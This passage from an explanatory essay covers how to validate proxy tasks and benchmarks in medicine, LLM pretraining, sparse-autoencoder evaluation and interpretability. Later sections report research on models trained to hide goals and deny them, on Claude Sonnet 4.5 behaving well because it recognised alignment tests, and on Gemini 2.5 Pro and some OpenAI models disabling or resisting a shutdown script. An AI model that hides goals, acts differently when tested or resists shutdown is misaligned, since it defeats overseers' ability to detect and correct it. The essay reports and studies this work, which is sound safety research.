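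Suppose 70 per cent of doctors pass a simulation test with design A and 40 per cent with design B. With either design, doctors who pass get 80 per cent of diagnoses right and those who fail get 60 per cent. Overall accuracy is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74 per cent with A and 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68 per cent with B, so the proxy correctly identifies the better design. Now suppose A also makes doctors overconfident, which lowers their accuracy by 10 points whether they pass or not. A's overall accuracy falls to 64 per cent, below B's 68. With each design, doctors who pass are still 20 points more accurate than those who fail, so a study of individual doctors would support using the test as a proxy, even though the design with the higher pass rate is now the worse one.

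Prentice's fourth condition would detect this in a large enough study. In a small study, the 10-point effect might not reach statistical significance, and the proxy would pass because there was too little data. The condition is also hard to meet. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a "very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

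Even a surrogate that meets all four conditions may not show what the treatment does. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the conditions ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. For instance, an attentive doctor will be good at both predicting a model's output and diagnosing patients, so the two scores will correlate even if the model's explanations are useless.

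Medical statisticians therefore also pool many trials and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome. Each trial counts as one data point, no matter how many patients it has. To do the same for simulation tasks, researchers would need perhaps a few dozen randomized experiments that each measure how much a design change improves both simulation and decisions.

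### Small training runs as proxies

None of the published studies discussed here has done that for explanations, but researchers have done something similar for language model training. A company choosing between two collections of training text usually can't train a full-size model on each, so it trains a small model on each and uses the collection that produced the better one. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) states the same requirement as the medical literature, which is that improvements in the small model should reliably predict improvements in the large one. Researchers can test this directly if the "large" model is small enough to train many times.

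Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with three random starting points each. They ranked the collections by how well the largest models did on ten multiple-choice tests. Earlier public sets of this kind had compared only two or six collections, which make one or 15 pairs, whereas 25 make 300. (The pairs overlap, and many of the collections are variants of one another, so this is less evidence than 300 separate comparisons would be.)

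Comparing 150-million-parameter models trained on different datasets correctly predicted which dataset would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model in about 80 per cent of pairs. Training one of the smaller models takes roughly 2 per cent of the computation needed for a larger one, because both the model and the amount of text are about a seventh of the size. Eight methods that extrapolated from several small model sizes did no better for the same computation.

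The results differed greatly between tests. Small models could rank the collections on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 100,000 times less computation than the target needed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing beat guessing except partly trained versions of the target models. Magnusson and colleagues found that prediction worked well when scores varied little between repeated runs or differed widely between collections. They could sometimes fix a bad proxy by changing the measure. Very small models almost never solve programming problems, so their scores on two programming tests were useless for ranking collections. Comparing the collections by the probability the models gave to the correct solution identified the better one about 80 per cent of the time. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

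Patel and colleagues used the same 25 collections and got more than 85 per cent of pairs right with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computation. They measured how often the next word of a worked solution was among the small model's five most likely guesses, and gave common words more weight. However, this was the best of their 80 measures on these collections, and they chose it after seeing the results. The fall from 0.88 to 0.78 in their other experiment suggests that some of the advantage would disappear on new collections.

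Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that comparisons like those in *DataDecide* use the wrong target. *DataDecide* trained every model of a given size with the same settings, but a company would adjust the settings to suit the text it had chosen. The most important setting is the learning rate, which determines how much the model changes at each step of training. In one of their tests, a small increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two datasets, a well-known collection and a version of it with more repeated text removed.

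Wang and colleagues explain this with a simplified calculation for a single training step. At learning rate η, the error on test data changes by about −η*g* + ½η²*h*, where *g* is how closely the training text pushes the model in the direction the test data require, and *h* reflects how quickly the benefit runs out as the step gets longer. Suppose text A has *g* = 10 and *h* = 8, and text B has *g* = 8 and *h* = 2. At η = 0.1, A lowers the error by 0.96 and B by 0.79. At η = 1, A lowers it by 6 and B by 7. At very low learning rates only *g* matters, and they argue that the ranking by *g* changes little with model size.

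They tested the idea on 23 collections, adjusting the large models' settings separately for each one. The correlation between the small models' ranking and the large models' ranking was below 0.75 with ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 with rates 10 to 100 times lower. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 mean that the small and large models rank about 78 and 88 per cent of pairs of collections in the same order. The lower rates therefore made the small models a better proxy, even though nobody would train a product that way. However, the large models had at most 1 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models.

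Small training runs can also be too insensitive to detect real differences. Earlier runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text had shown almost no difference between carefully tuned network designs. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared designs in 64 runs, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Canon layers, which add lightweight connections between neighbouring tokens, improved the average score on 13 benchmarks in all eight matched comparisons, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Random variation could have hidden gains that small in the earlier runs.

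Allen-Zhu had first found the benefit of Canon layers using artificial exercises for models of under 100 million parameters. Each exercise tests one skill, such as following a chain of facts, and the exercises also predicted several differences between other designs. This is good evidence that a small, artificial proxy can be more informative than a larger, more realistic one. But Allen-Zhu tested his own earlier proposal on only four families of networks, so the exercises need the same kind of test on designs that other people choose.

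His results also show that a proxy's usefulness depends on the target. Some of the networks, called linear models, compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every token. They matched or beat ordinary transformers on the 13-benchmark average but couldn't reliably find a person's year of birth in a 500-token passage. A small run that predicted the benchmark average perfectly could still lead a developer to choose the wrong design for a program that has to look things up in patients' records.

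### Valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves

A proxy for explanations can also fail a validation study because the target task leaves explanations nothing to improve. If doctors already diagnose nearly every case correctly, all ten designs will produce about the same results and their ranking will be mostly noise. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to check for this, which treats an explanation as information for a decision. The researcher specifies the possible actions, the unknown facts that determine which action is best, and a payoff for each combination. Guo and colleagues then define three quantities:

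- The *theoretic value* is *R*ₓ − *R*₀. Here *R*ₓ is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of all the information about each case, and *R*₀ is the payoff of one who knows only how common each outcome is.
- The *human-complementary value* is *R*ₓ − *R*ₕ, where *R*ₕ is the most an ideal decision-maker could achieve by knowing only what people decided without the explanation. It measures how much useful information people have left unused.
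- The *behavioural value* is the difference in people's average payoff with and without the explanation, which researchers measure in a randomized experiment.

The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. A program computes an explanation, such as a LIME or SHAP chart, from the patient's record and the model's prediction, so someone who could make perfect use of both would learn nothing from it. The explanation can only help people extract information they would otherwise miss, and they can't gain more than the record contains.

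In the main example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while no biopsy scores 0.5 in either case, so the best decision is to perform one only if the probability of disease is above 50 per cent. Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate the theoretic value at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the ideal decision-maker would score without seeing any records.

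These numbers fit a doctor who would get 0.5 by never performing a biopsy and 0.62 by using the records perfectly. For example, if 30 of every 100 patients had a 90 per cent probability of disease based on their records and the rest had less than 50 per cent, the best payoff would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the decisions made without explanations captured almost none of the available gain. But Guo and colleagues inferred those decisions from radiology reports by a fixed rule, and real doctors might have done better. They did not run an experiment with doctors, so this example has no estimate of behavioural value.

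They also reanalysed two experiments that did measure the effect on people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, they scored about 0.1 above guessing, out of a possible 0.5. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 0.10, about a quarter of the remaining 0.4, and showing similar reviews raised it by 0.08. But highlighting random words raised it by 0.07, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the content of the explanations, such as closer reading.

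In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. None of the four kinds of explanation clearly improved accuracy, and most contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements did not already reflect. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this result, though they did the calculation after the result was known. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on the Columbia University statistics blog, Hullman recommends checking the theoretic value first, then the human-complementary value, and running the experiment only if both are high.

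The answer depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for doing no biopsy were 0.8 instead of 0.5, because the procedure was dangerous, a biopsy would still be the better choice for the same 30 patients, but the value of the records would fall from 0.12 to 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.03. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of payoffs when people can't agree on them. They also have to group similar records before estimating *R*ₓ, because an ideal decision-maker who had seen each X-ray only once would seem to know every answer. The theoretic value is therefore an estimate that depends on the grouping.

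## Checking a proxy when the target cannot be observed

When nobody can measure the target, researchers can still test the proxy on artificial cases with known answers, or compare its scores with those of other tests. Both checks work only if someone has said what the score is supposed to measure.

### Defining the property and the claim

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that such articles seldom use statistical tests. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword, used a small language model to exclude unsuitable matches, and divided the rest among 29 experts.

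Of the 445 articles, 78.2 per cent defined the property they set out to measure. But 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent of the articles gave a definition that most researchers would accept. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3 per cent relied entirely on data that was easy to get. About half of the articles (53.4 per cent) presented some evidence of construct validity, although this could be just an argument that the design reflected what users want. Only 31.2 per cent included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

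These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for designers:

- Define the property, including its parts and what it excludes.
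- Prevent other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
- If the data come from an older benchmark, report its weaknesses.
- Test for leaked answers and keep some items secret.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Study the errors that models make.
- Explain why the benchmark measures the property.

Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems whose creators recommended it for studying informal reasoning. To solve a problem, a model has to read the text, reason about it and do the arithmetic. They suggest letting models answer with a formula for software to evaluate, so that arithmetic errors don't count as failures of reasoning. They also suggest rating how much reading and how much reasoning each problem requires. They consider GSM8K generally valid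 for school mathematics, but want a clearer argument from anyone who uses it to measure logical reasoning.

A designer could follow the whole checklist and still choose the wrong task. Studying the models' errors is probably the best protection against this. If models mostly fail by misreading the questions, for example, the designer learns that the benchmark measures reading.

Freiesleben and Zezulka start from the claim instead of the benchmark. One of their cases is the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 models predicted outcomes such as school grades and material hardship for 15-year-olds. The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best model scored 0.23 for hardship and 0.19 for grades. These low scores led some researchers to ask whether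 life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. Nobody can observe that directly, because the claim is about every possible model.

The approach has four steps, which Freiesleben and Zezulka take from educational testing:

1. State the inference. Here it is that no model could predict life outcomes much better than these did.
2. List the conditions that would make it valid. The models must have been varied enough and the sample large enough, the survey must have covered everything relevant, and the outcomes must be typical of life outcomes in general.
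3. Gather evidence for and against each condition. If a larger survey led to much better predictions, for example, the sample was too small.
4. Narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

A survey is unlikely to have covered everything relevant to a teenager's grades. A safer claim is that the methods of 2017 could not predict these outcomes well from these data.

Results on the copy of ImageNet made from new photographs support claims about model rankings more than claims about error rates. Freiesleben and Zezulka also point to a study of 16 models whose ranking stayed nearly the same on other image tasks. But the models' leads over one another shrank when experts gave each image all the labels that applied, so the size of a model's lead is less certain than its rank.

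### Testing metrics on data with known features

Nobody can directly observe how well a sparse autoencoder has captured a language model's concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the metrics in SAEBench, which he helped create and which is the standard collection for comparing autoencoders. He checked whether each metric gives the same result when repeated, improves as an autoencoder trains, and agrees with the truth on artificial data.

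For the Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) metric, researchers train a classifier to recognize, say, doctors from biographies in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. They then switch off the ten autoencoder features most closely associated with gender and measure how much this reduces the classifier's bias. For the Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) metric, they train classifiers for four professions and switch off the features that matter most to one of them. The score is how much more accuracy that classifier loses than the other three. Researchers can also switch off more features, up to 500.

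To measure noise, Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, which determine a program's random choices. The most stable metric was a version of probing that uses the 113 datasets from the comparison of autoencoders with simple classifiers. It averaged 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002. SCR averaged 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008, and TPP averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, about 40 per cent of its average score.

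These figures can be used to calculate how much two autoencoders' scores must differ before the difference can be distinguished from variation between runs. If one score has a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Because *s* is estimated from only five runs, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78, so the threshold is 2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*. Two autoencoders scored once each must therefore differ by about 0.008 on the probing metric, 0.031 on SCR, and 0.083 on TPP with 50 features. The TPP threshold is nearly as large as the average TPP score of 0.094.

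Chanin then trained four autoencoders on a real language model and scored each at 28 points during training. When he switched off 500 features, both SCR and TPP got worse as training went on. When he switched off the usual ten, SCR still fell for two of the four autoencoders. Taken literally, the scores would mean that training makes an autoencoder worse. This check assumes that training helps, which isn't certain, because training doesn't directly reward finding the model's true concepts.

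The artificial data don't require that assumption. To make them for *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) chose 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, one for each feature, and built each artificial activation by adding up about 34 of them. To make the data more realistic, they made some features much more common than others and arranged 10,880 of the features in trees, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and never together with "poodle".

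Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five types on these data and measured how closely their directions matched the true ones. He calculated how well each metric's ranking of the autoencoders agreed with their ranking by this measure. Each autoencoder had room for only 4,096 features, so he assumed it would learn roughly the most common ones. As a control, he repeated some tests with rarer features, where scores should not depend on the autoencoder's quality.

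| Metric | Fewest features | More features | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing (1, 4 or 16 features) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for rare features (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 features) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP for rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 features) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing worked as it should. TPP scores were unrelated to quality with ten features, and in every setting they tracked quality more closely on the control than on the real test. With 500 features, SCR tended to rank better autoencoders lower. SCR did fairly well with ten features, but 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders still scored higher than a perfect one that Chanin had built from the true features. He recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR.

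The metrics that did well have weaknesses too. With 16 features, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on probing for single features, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When Chanin shuffled the directions of an autoencoder trained on a real language model, so that each feature had the wrong one, its probing and automated interpretability scores didn't change, because neither metric uses the directions. SCR and TPP fell to about zero. A researcher who stops using SCR and TPP therefore needs another test of the directions, such as the causal editing score, which also fell sharply.

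Small improvements are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of one type of autoencoder three times each. Only seven of 34 metrics clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant won in each of the three runs. A researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a winner mostly by chance.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their data a "controlled lower-bound test". An autoencoder that fails on this data, where the activations really are sums of a few directions, is unlikely to succeed on a real model, where they may not be. Success is much weaker evidence, and Chanin acknowledges that even a metric that passed all his checks could be wrong about real language models. He also couldn't test automated interpretability or causal editing this way, because artificial features have no meaning in words.

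The strongest evidence that the artificial data resemble real data is that five findings from real language models recur in them. One is that Matryoshka autoencoders do well on SAEBench although they reconstruct activations poorly. But this evidence is partly circular, since researchers can't use agreement with SAEBench to justify the data and then use the data to judge SAEBench. The results may also depend on details of the data. When Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their strength varied, the correlation between SCR and quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variation involved only five autoencoders, so part of that range may be chance. The case against SCR and TPP is still good, because the declines during training came from a real language model.

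### Planting a behaviour to be found

Researchers can also create a known answer inside a real language model by training it to behave in an unusual way and to hide this. They then test whether an investigator who doesn't know about the behaviour can find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind "auditing game" that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Teams identified a model's hidden goal of getting high scores from its reward model, using methods that included sparse autoencoders.

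One hidden goal is too few to compare methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It could chat with the model under investigation and use one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses about the behaviour was right.

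The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read the suspect model's activations helped with some of the models trained on documents (46.9 per cent on average, against 40.2 with chat alone), but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations.

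Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools did well when tested alone but didn't help the investigator. The tools' output contained the evidence, but the investigator didn't use the tools enough, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A test of a tool's output is therefore a poor proxy for the tool's usefulness. Similarly, users in the trial of medical advice learned less from the chatbots than the chatbots could have told them.

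Researchers know the answer in such a test, but a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Szablewski and colleagues examined this with three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. They planted each one in small language models by seven training methods and adjusted the training so that most versions showed the behaviour about equally often. The training method still greatly affected how easily the tools found the behaviour. It was often harder to find when the researchers worked it into a normal stage of training, as might happen by accident, and usually much harder when a model had learned it from the answers of a model from a different family.

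Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a tool's success on current models with planted behaviours is doubtful evidence that it will succeed on natural ones. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models. Even so, researchers who use planted behaviours should plant each one in several ways and check whether the tools rank the same each time.

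### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Questions about natural behaviours can also have known answers, if they concern what would happen under different conditions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had a language model look for odd responses to real users' prompts and test what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma model explained a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigating model renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it.

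The evaluation is a simulation task in which a predictor reads the original conversation and judges whether a specific edit to the prompt would change how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues set the correct answer to yes if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and to no if the change was 15 points or less. These labels don't depend on anyone's opinion of what makes a good explanation. The false claims that an edit would change the rate were hard to dismiss, because the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

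The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, did no better than with the conversation alone when it was also given any of three tools that read the model's activations. The tools were sparse autoencoders and two methods that describe activations in ordinary language. Their output usually included references to both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. For one of the tools, another language model found an explicit statement of cause in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit mattered.

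Karvonen and colleagues point out that nobody needs a tool for these questions, because anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. They defend the evaluation as a proxy with the following argument:

1. Interpretability tools are most valuable where no other method can check the answer, for example when developers want to know whether a model silently recognized that it was being tested.
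2. In those cases, nobody can tell how reliable the tools are.
3. An evaluation with known answers can ask the same kind of question, namely why a model did something unusual.
4. A tool that improves on such questions has probably become more reliable, which gives developers more reason to trust it where they can't check. A tool that fails on them is less likely to succeed on harder ones.

Karvonen and colleagues recognize that the third step is the weakest. The evaluation covers only causes that someone can change by editing a prompt, so its value depends on how much those causes have in common with the ones developers want tools to find. The researchers are moderately optimistic because many of the edits change how the model interprets its input, such as how it reads an ambiguous sentence, and a tool that reads activations should be able to detect that change.

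The lack of improvement would be more informative if some other method had succeeded. Chanin could test his metrics on a perfect autoencoder, but nobody knows the best possible score here. Tools that change the prompt or the activations might do better, but Karvonen and colleagues had to exclude them because using them would come close to running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behaviour. These models improved considerably, but none clearly did better than Claude Opus 4.8 given only the conversation. The conversation may already contain most of the information that helps predict the result without running the experiment, in which case even a good tool would add little.

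### Comparing benchmarks with one another

Researchers who can't create a known answer can still check convergent and discriminant validity by comparing existing tests with each other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the property it was meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. After excluding eight benchmarks that didn't separate the models well or caused formatting problems, they compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

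Benchmarks of the same ability usually agreed, but reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another. Desai and colleagues confirmed this using answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two statistical models, one that gave each language model a single level of ability and one that gave it a separate level for each benchmark. They then measured how much better the separate levels predicted answers that had been left out of the fitting, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement was 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark and 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so reasoning was no easier to distinguish from knowledge than one reasoning benchmark was from another.

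The method can detect a difference where there is one. A model can do well on refusal benchmarks by refusing nearly everything, so researchers created benchmarks of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). When Desai and colleagues paired refusal benchmarks with over-refusal benchmarks, using separate levels improved prediction by 0.062, and models that scored well on one kind tended to score badly on the other.

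Desai and colleagues tested what predicted agreement between benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, had about twice the effect of being meant to measure the same property (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between grading by a language model and all other formats, the effect of a shared property disappeared. The two effects are hard to separate if one property is mostly tested in one format. A clearer case is a multiple-choice benchmark of refusal, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks that used free answers. Campbell and Fiske described the same problem in tests of social intelligence in 1959.

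BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that simply reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by a difference of 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

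This is good evidence that a model can raise its BBQ accuracy by reasoning better, and the gym question shows how. It is weaker evidence that BBQ accuracy doesn't measure bias at all, because bias benchmarks often agreed poorly with one another. Even a sound measure of one kind of bias might have agreed poorly with the rest.

Desai and colleagues make a similar point about safety in general. A property can have several parts that don't vary together. The Apgar score, for example, adds up five signs of a newborn's condition, and it is useful even if the signs are unrelated. A model might likewise refuse to help with weapons but not with fraud. Two sound benchmarks of refusal could then disagree because their designers define refusal differently, and many designers don't define it precisely.

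They also didn't adjust for general ability. The models had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to be better at everything, so almost any two tests of ability will agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends the latent factor model as the simplest way to express convergent and discriminant validity in mathematics. In its standard form, each score is a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities plus error. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between two tests, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their correlations with general ability, then the correlation that remains after removing general ability is:

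(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁*r*₂) ÷ √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

Suppose two reasoning tests correlate at 0.75, a reasoning test and a knowledge test correlate at 0.70, and every test correlates at 0.80 with general ability. Controlling for general ability reduces the first correlation to (0.75 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36 = 0.31 and the second to (0.70 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36 = 0.17. The gap between them grows from 0.05 to 0.14, which makes it clearer that the two reasoning tests have more in common with each other than a reasoning test has with a knowledge test. After such an adjustment, reasoning and knowledge might look more distinct, and BBQ might look less like a test of reasoning in particular. Desai and colleagues suggest this analysis for future work.

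### A procedure for a new proxy

A researcher with a new proxy and no way to measure the target could combine these checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Write down the property, the claim and the conditions under which the score would support it. This rules out claims so vague that no result could count against them.
2. Score the same system several times with different random seeds. This shows which differences between systems are too small to tell apart from noise.
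3. Score a system that lacks the property, such as an untrained or deliberately broken one, and if possible one that has it perfectly. If the broken system does about as well as a normal one, the score doesn't depend on the property. If the perfect one does worse than ordinary ones, the score penalizes the property.
4. Remove or change other things that might produce a high score, such as the answer format or the wording. This rules out the particular shortcuts that the researcher has thought of.
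5. Create cases with known answers in several different ways, with artificial data, planted behaviours or edited prompts. This can rule out a proxy that fails even when the answer is known, and show whether its success depends on how someone constructed the cases.
6. Compare the scores with those of existing tests, including tests of other properties in the same format, and adjust for general ability. This can rule out that the proxy mostly measures the format or how good a system is overall. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so a designer can do this by running some of the same models on the new benchmark.
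7. Narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, for example from scores to rankings, or from all behaviours to planted ones. This rules out conclusions that depend on conditions nobody has tested, but a proxy that passes every step may still fail on the real target.

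## Whether proxy tasks should steer interpretability research

Even when a proxy task has been well checked, a field must still decide how much of its research the task should guide. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain models through their weights and activations, have argued about this since December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its aim of fully understanding how networks work. The team argued that researchers easily fool themselves about their progress and that proxy tasks are essential for measuring it. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, Rob Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

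### Google DeepMind's argument

The team calls its real goal a "North Star", meaning a step towards making artificial general intelligence turn out well, such as stopping future models from acting differently when they recognize a test. Those models don't exist yet, so researchers need a proxy task they can try now, such as suppressing the same behaviour in a current model. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would make researchers believe they were closer to the North Star.

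Bayes' theorem makes this criterion more exact. Suppose a researcher gives a method a 20 per cent chance of working on future models, and thinks a working method would pass the proxy task 80 per cent of the time. If a method that doesn't work would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance to 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67 per cent. If a method that doesn't work would pass 60 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 25 per cent. The researcher has to guess these pass rates, because nobody can measure them on models that don't exist yet.

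Google DeepMind's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests because it had become much better at recognizing them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activations while it worked. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method, though the DeepMind team would have expected them to make such changes easier. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the subtraction itself might have caused misbehaviour, but doubts it.

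The team also describes what it lost by judging autoencoders on convenient scores. It spent much of 2024 working on autoencoders and at first measured how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. New designs improved the score, but it was unclear what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post, Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of that year.

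The team learned more once it tried using autoencoders for specific tasks. It had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things. They were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, such as that a model represents whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing. Nanda says simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team cut back its autoencoder research as a result, a decision it thinks it would have struggled to make confidently from reconstruction scores.

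This is one team's account of its own work, and nobody knows how much faster the team would have learned with other measures. But its complaint about the score is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' later finding that good reconstruction doesn't show how much an autoencoder has found.

Proxy tasks needn't be practical applications. A researcher who claims to understand a behaviour can predict what will change it, and then check. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that the shutdown did, Gemini always complied. Some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same change, so the explanation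 may not apply to them.

Google DeepMind warns that Goodhart's law applies to its own recommendation. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, to replace the proxy when it does, and usually to wait if the best available proxy is very poor. The weakest part of the proposal seems to be that it gives no procedure for noticing when a proxy has stopped tracking a goal nobody can observe.

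### Agreement with the 2020 critique

Buçinca and colleagues warned against relying on proxy tasks in 2020, and Google DeepMind now recommends them, but both want measurements more closely linked to use. Buçinca and colleagues objected to easily collected predictions and ratings, while Google DeepMind objects to automatically computed reconstruction scores. Suppressing test recognition in a current model is close to the target task, in the 2020 study's terms, but carried out on an earlier model.

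Buçinca and colleagues could check their proxy by running a realistic decision task and comparing the results. Google DeepMind's target lies in the future, so its researchers have to judge for themselves whether success on a proxy task would be informative, and people who have spent months on a task may judge generously. The 2020 study also examined whether an explanation helps the person who receives it, while most of Google DeepMind's examples have no user except the researcher, so a method could succeed on all of them and still be useless to a doctor.

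### Whether discoveries can be planned

The longest discussion under Google DeepMind's post began with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. His argument was roughly this:

1. Important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity.
2. For the greatest of them, it is nearly impossible to say in advance what they will be good for. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, least of all before he had worked it out.
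3. Researchers who have to name a goal first, and expect results within about ten years, will avoid such work.
4. A field that chooses its projects this way will therefore miss important discoveries.

The second premise is plausible, but it gives little guidance on what to work on. People remember Newton and forget the curious researchers who found nothing, so his example can't show how often curiosity succeeds. Google DeepMind replies that recognizing great ideas is harder than persevering with them. It accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to keep doing it, but suspects that too many already do it because they enjoy it. It suggests exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that would confirm the findings. It says researchers who can't find one may continue, but should do so deliberately.

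Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from limited improvements, which can substantially reduce the risks of AI. Ngo then clarified that he had aimed much of his criticism at other parts of AI safety research, which he considers less principled than pragmatic interpretability. He still wants more work that could explain something fundamental about intelligence, because he thinks engineering without such an explanation depends on luck. So they disagree partly about whether limited improvements reliably make AI safer, and a result in interpretability is unlikely to settle that.

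### A single number for auditing

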